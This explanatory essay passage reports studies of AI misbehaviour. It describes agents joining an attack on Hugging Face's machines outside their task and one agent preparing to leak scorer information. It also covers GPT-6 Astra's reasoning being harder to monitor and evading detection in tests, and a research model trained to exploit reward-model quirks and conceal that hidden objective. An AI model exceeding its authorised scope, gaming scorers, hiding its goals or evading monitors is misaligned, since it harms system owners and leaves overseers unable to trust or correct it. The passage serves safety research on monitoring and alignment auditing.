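A third agent set up a script that would send the others information about the scorer once the agent had submitted its own work. Minutes before submitting, it deleted the script because it calculated that the script was more likely to spoil its own result than to help. An observer who saw only the setup might have expected the agent to go through with the plan, but the script was easy to remove, so setting it up had not committed the agent to anything.

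The agents' moral doubts poorly predicted their actions. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One decided not to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined the attack. One wrote that it was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part.

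Even so, the written reasoning was valuable evidence, because the agents apparently had little reason to fake it. They expected the scorer to look at their actions but not their reasoning. Many looked for ways to make their actions seem legitimate, while a search found no attempts to manipulate their own reasoning. This reverses the usual assumption that actions are harder to fake than words. An observer should give the most weight to whatever the agent isn't trying to control, here its private reasoning.

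### When written reasoning reveals less

OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, a week after the investigators published their findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests where OpenAI pushed it to avoid detection, it succeeded.

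Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so it mainly shows what Astra can do, not what it tends to do. But in its standard tests, OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than earlier models' reasoning, according to the more detailed OpenAI documentation quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

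OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned, meaning that it behaves more as its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged it for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean that Astra misbehaved less often, or that it misbehaved just as often but the monitors noticed less of it. Other tests found that Astra was better at staying within its authorised limits, which supports the first explanation, although a model that recognises tests might also do well on those.

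Future models' reasoning may be even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of "looped Transformers", a design that lets a model run its calculations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. They mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until models did most of their reasoning where nobody could read it.

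### Looking inside the model

OpenAI concludes that researchers need ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading its reasoning. Samuel Marks and co-authors tested some of these methods in 2025 by training a model with a hidden objective and asking other researchers to find the objective.

The hidden objective concerned reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and co-authors invented 52 quirks that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on documents describing these quirks and then trained it to exploit most of them. The finished model also exploited quirks that appeared only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective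 when asked.

Someone who saw the model add chocolate to a recipe would probably have concluded that it had strange taste in food. To find the real explanation, they would have had to notice what its many odd behaviors had in common.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as an ordinary user would, and did not find it.

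This is encouraging for anyone with access to a model's internals, but only one team had to work without it, and that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The successful teams also had the training data, so we can't tell how much looking inside the model helped them. And all four teams knew they were looking for something suspicious. An investigator studying an ordinary model wouldn't know whether it had a hidden objective.
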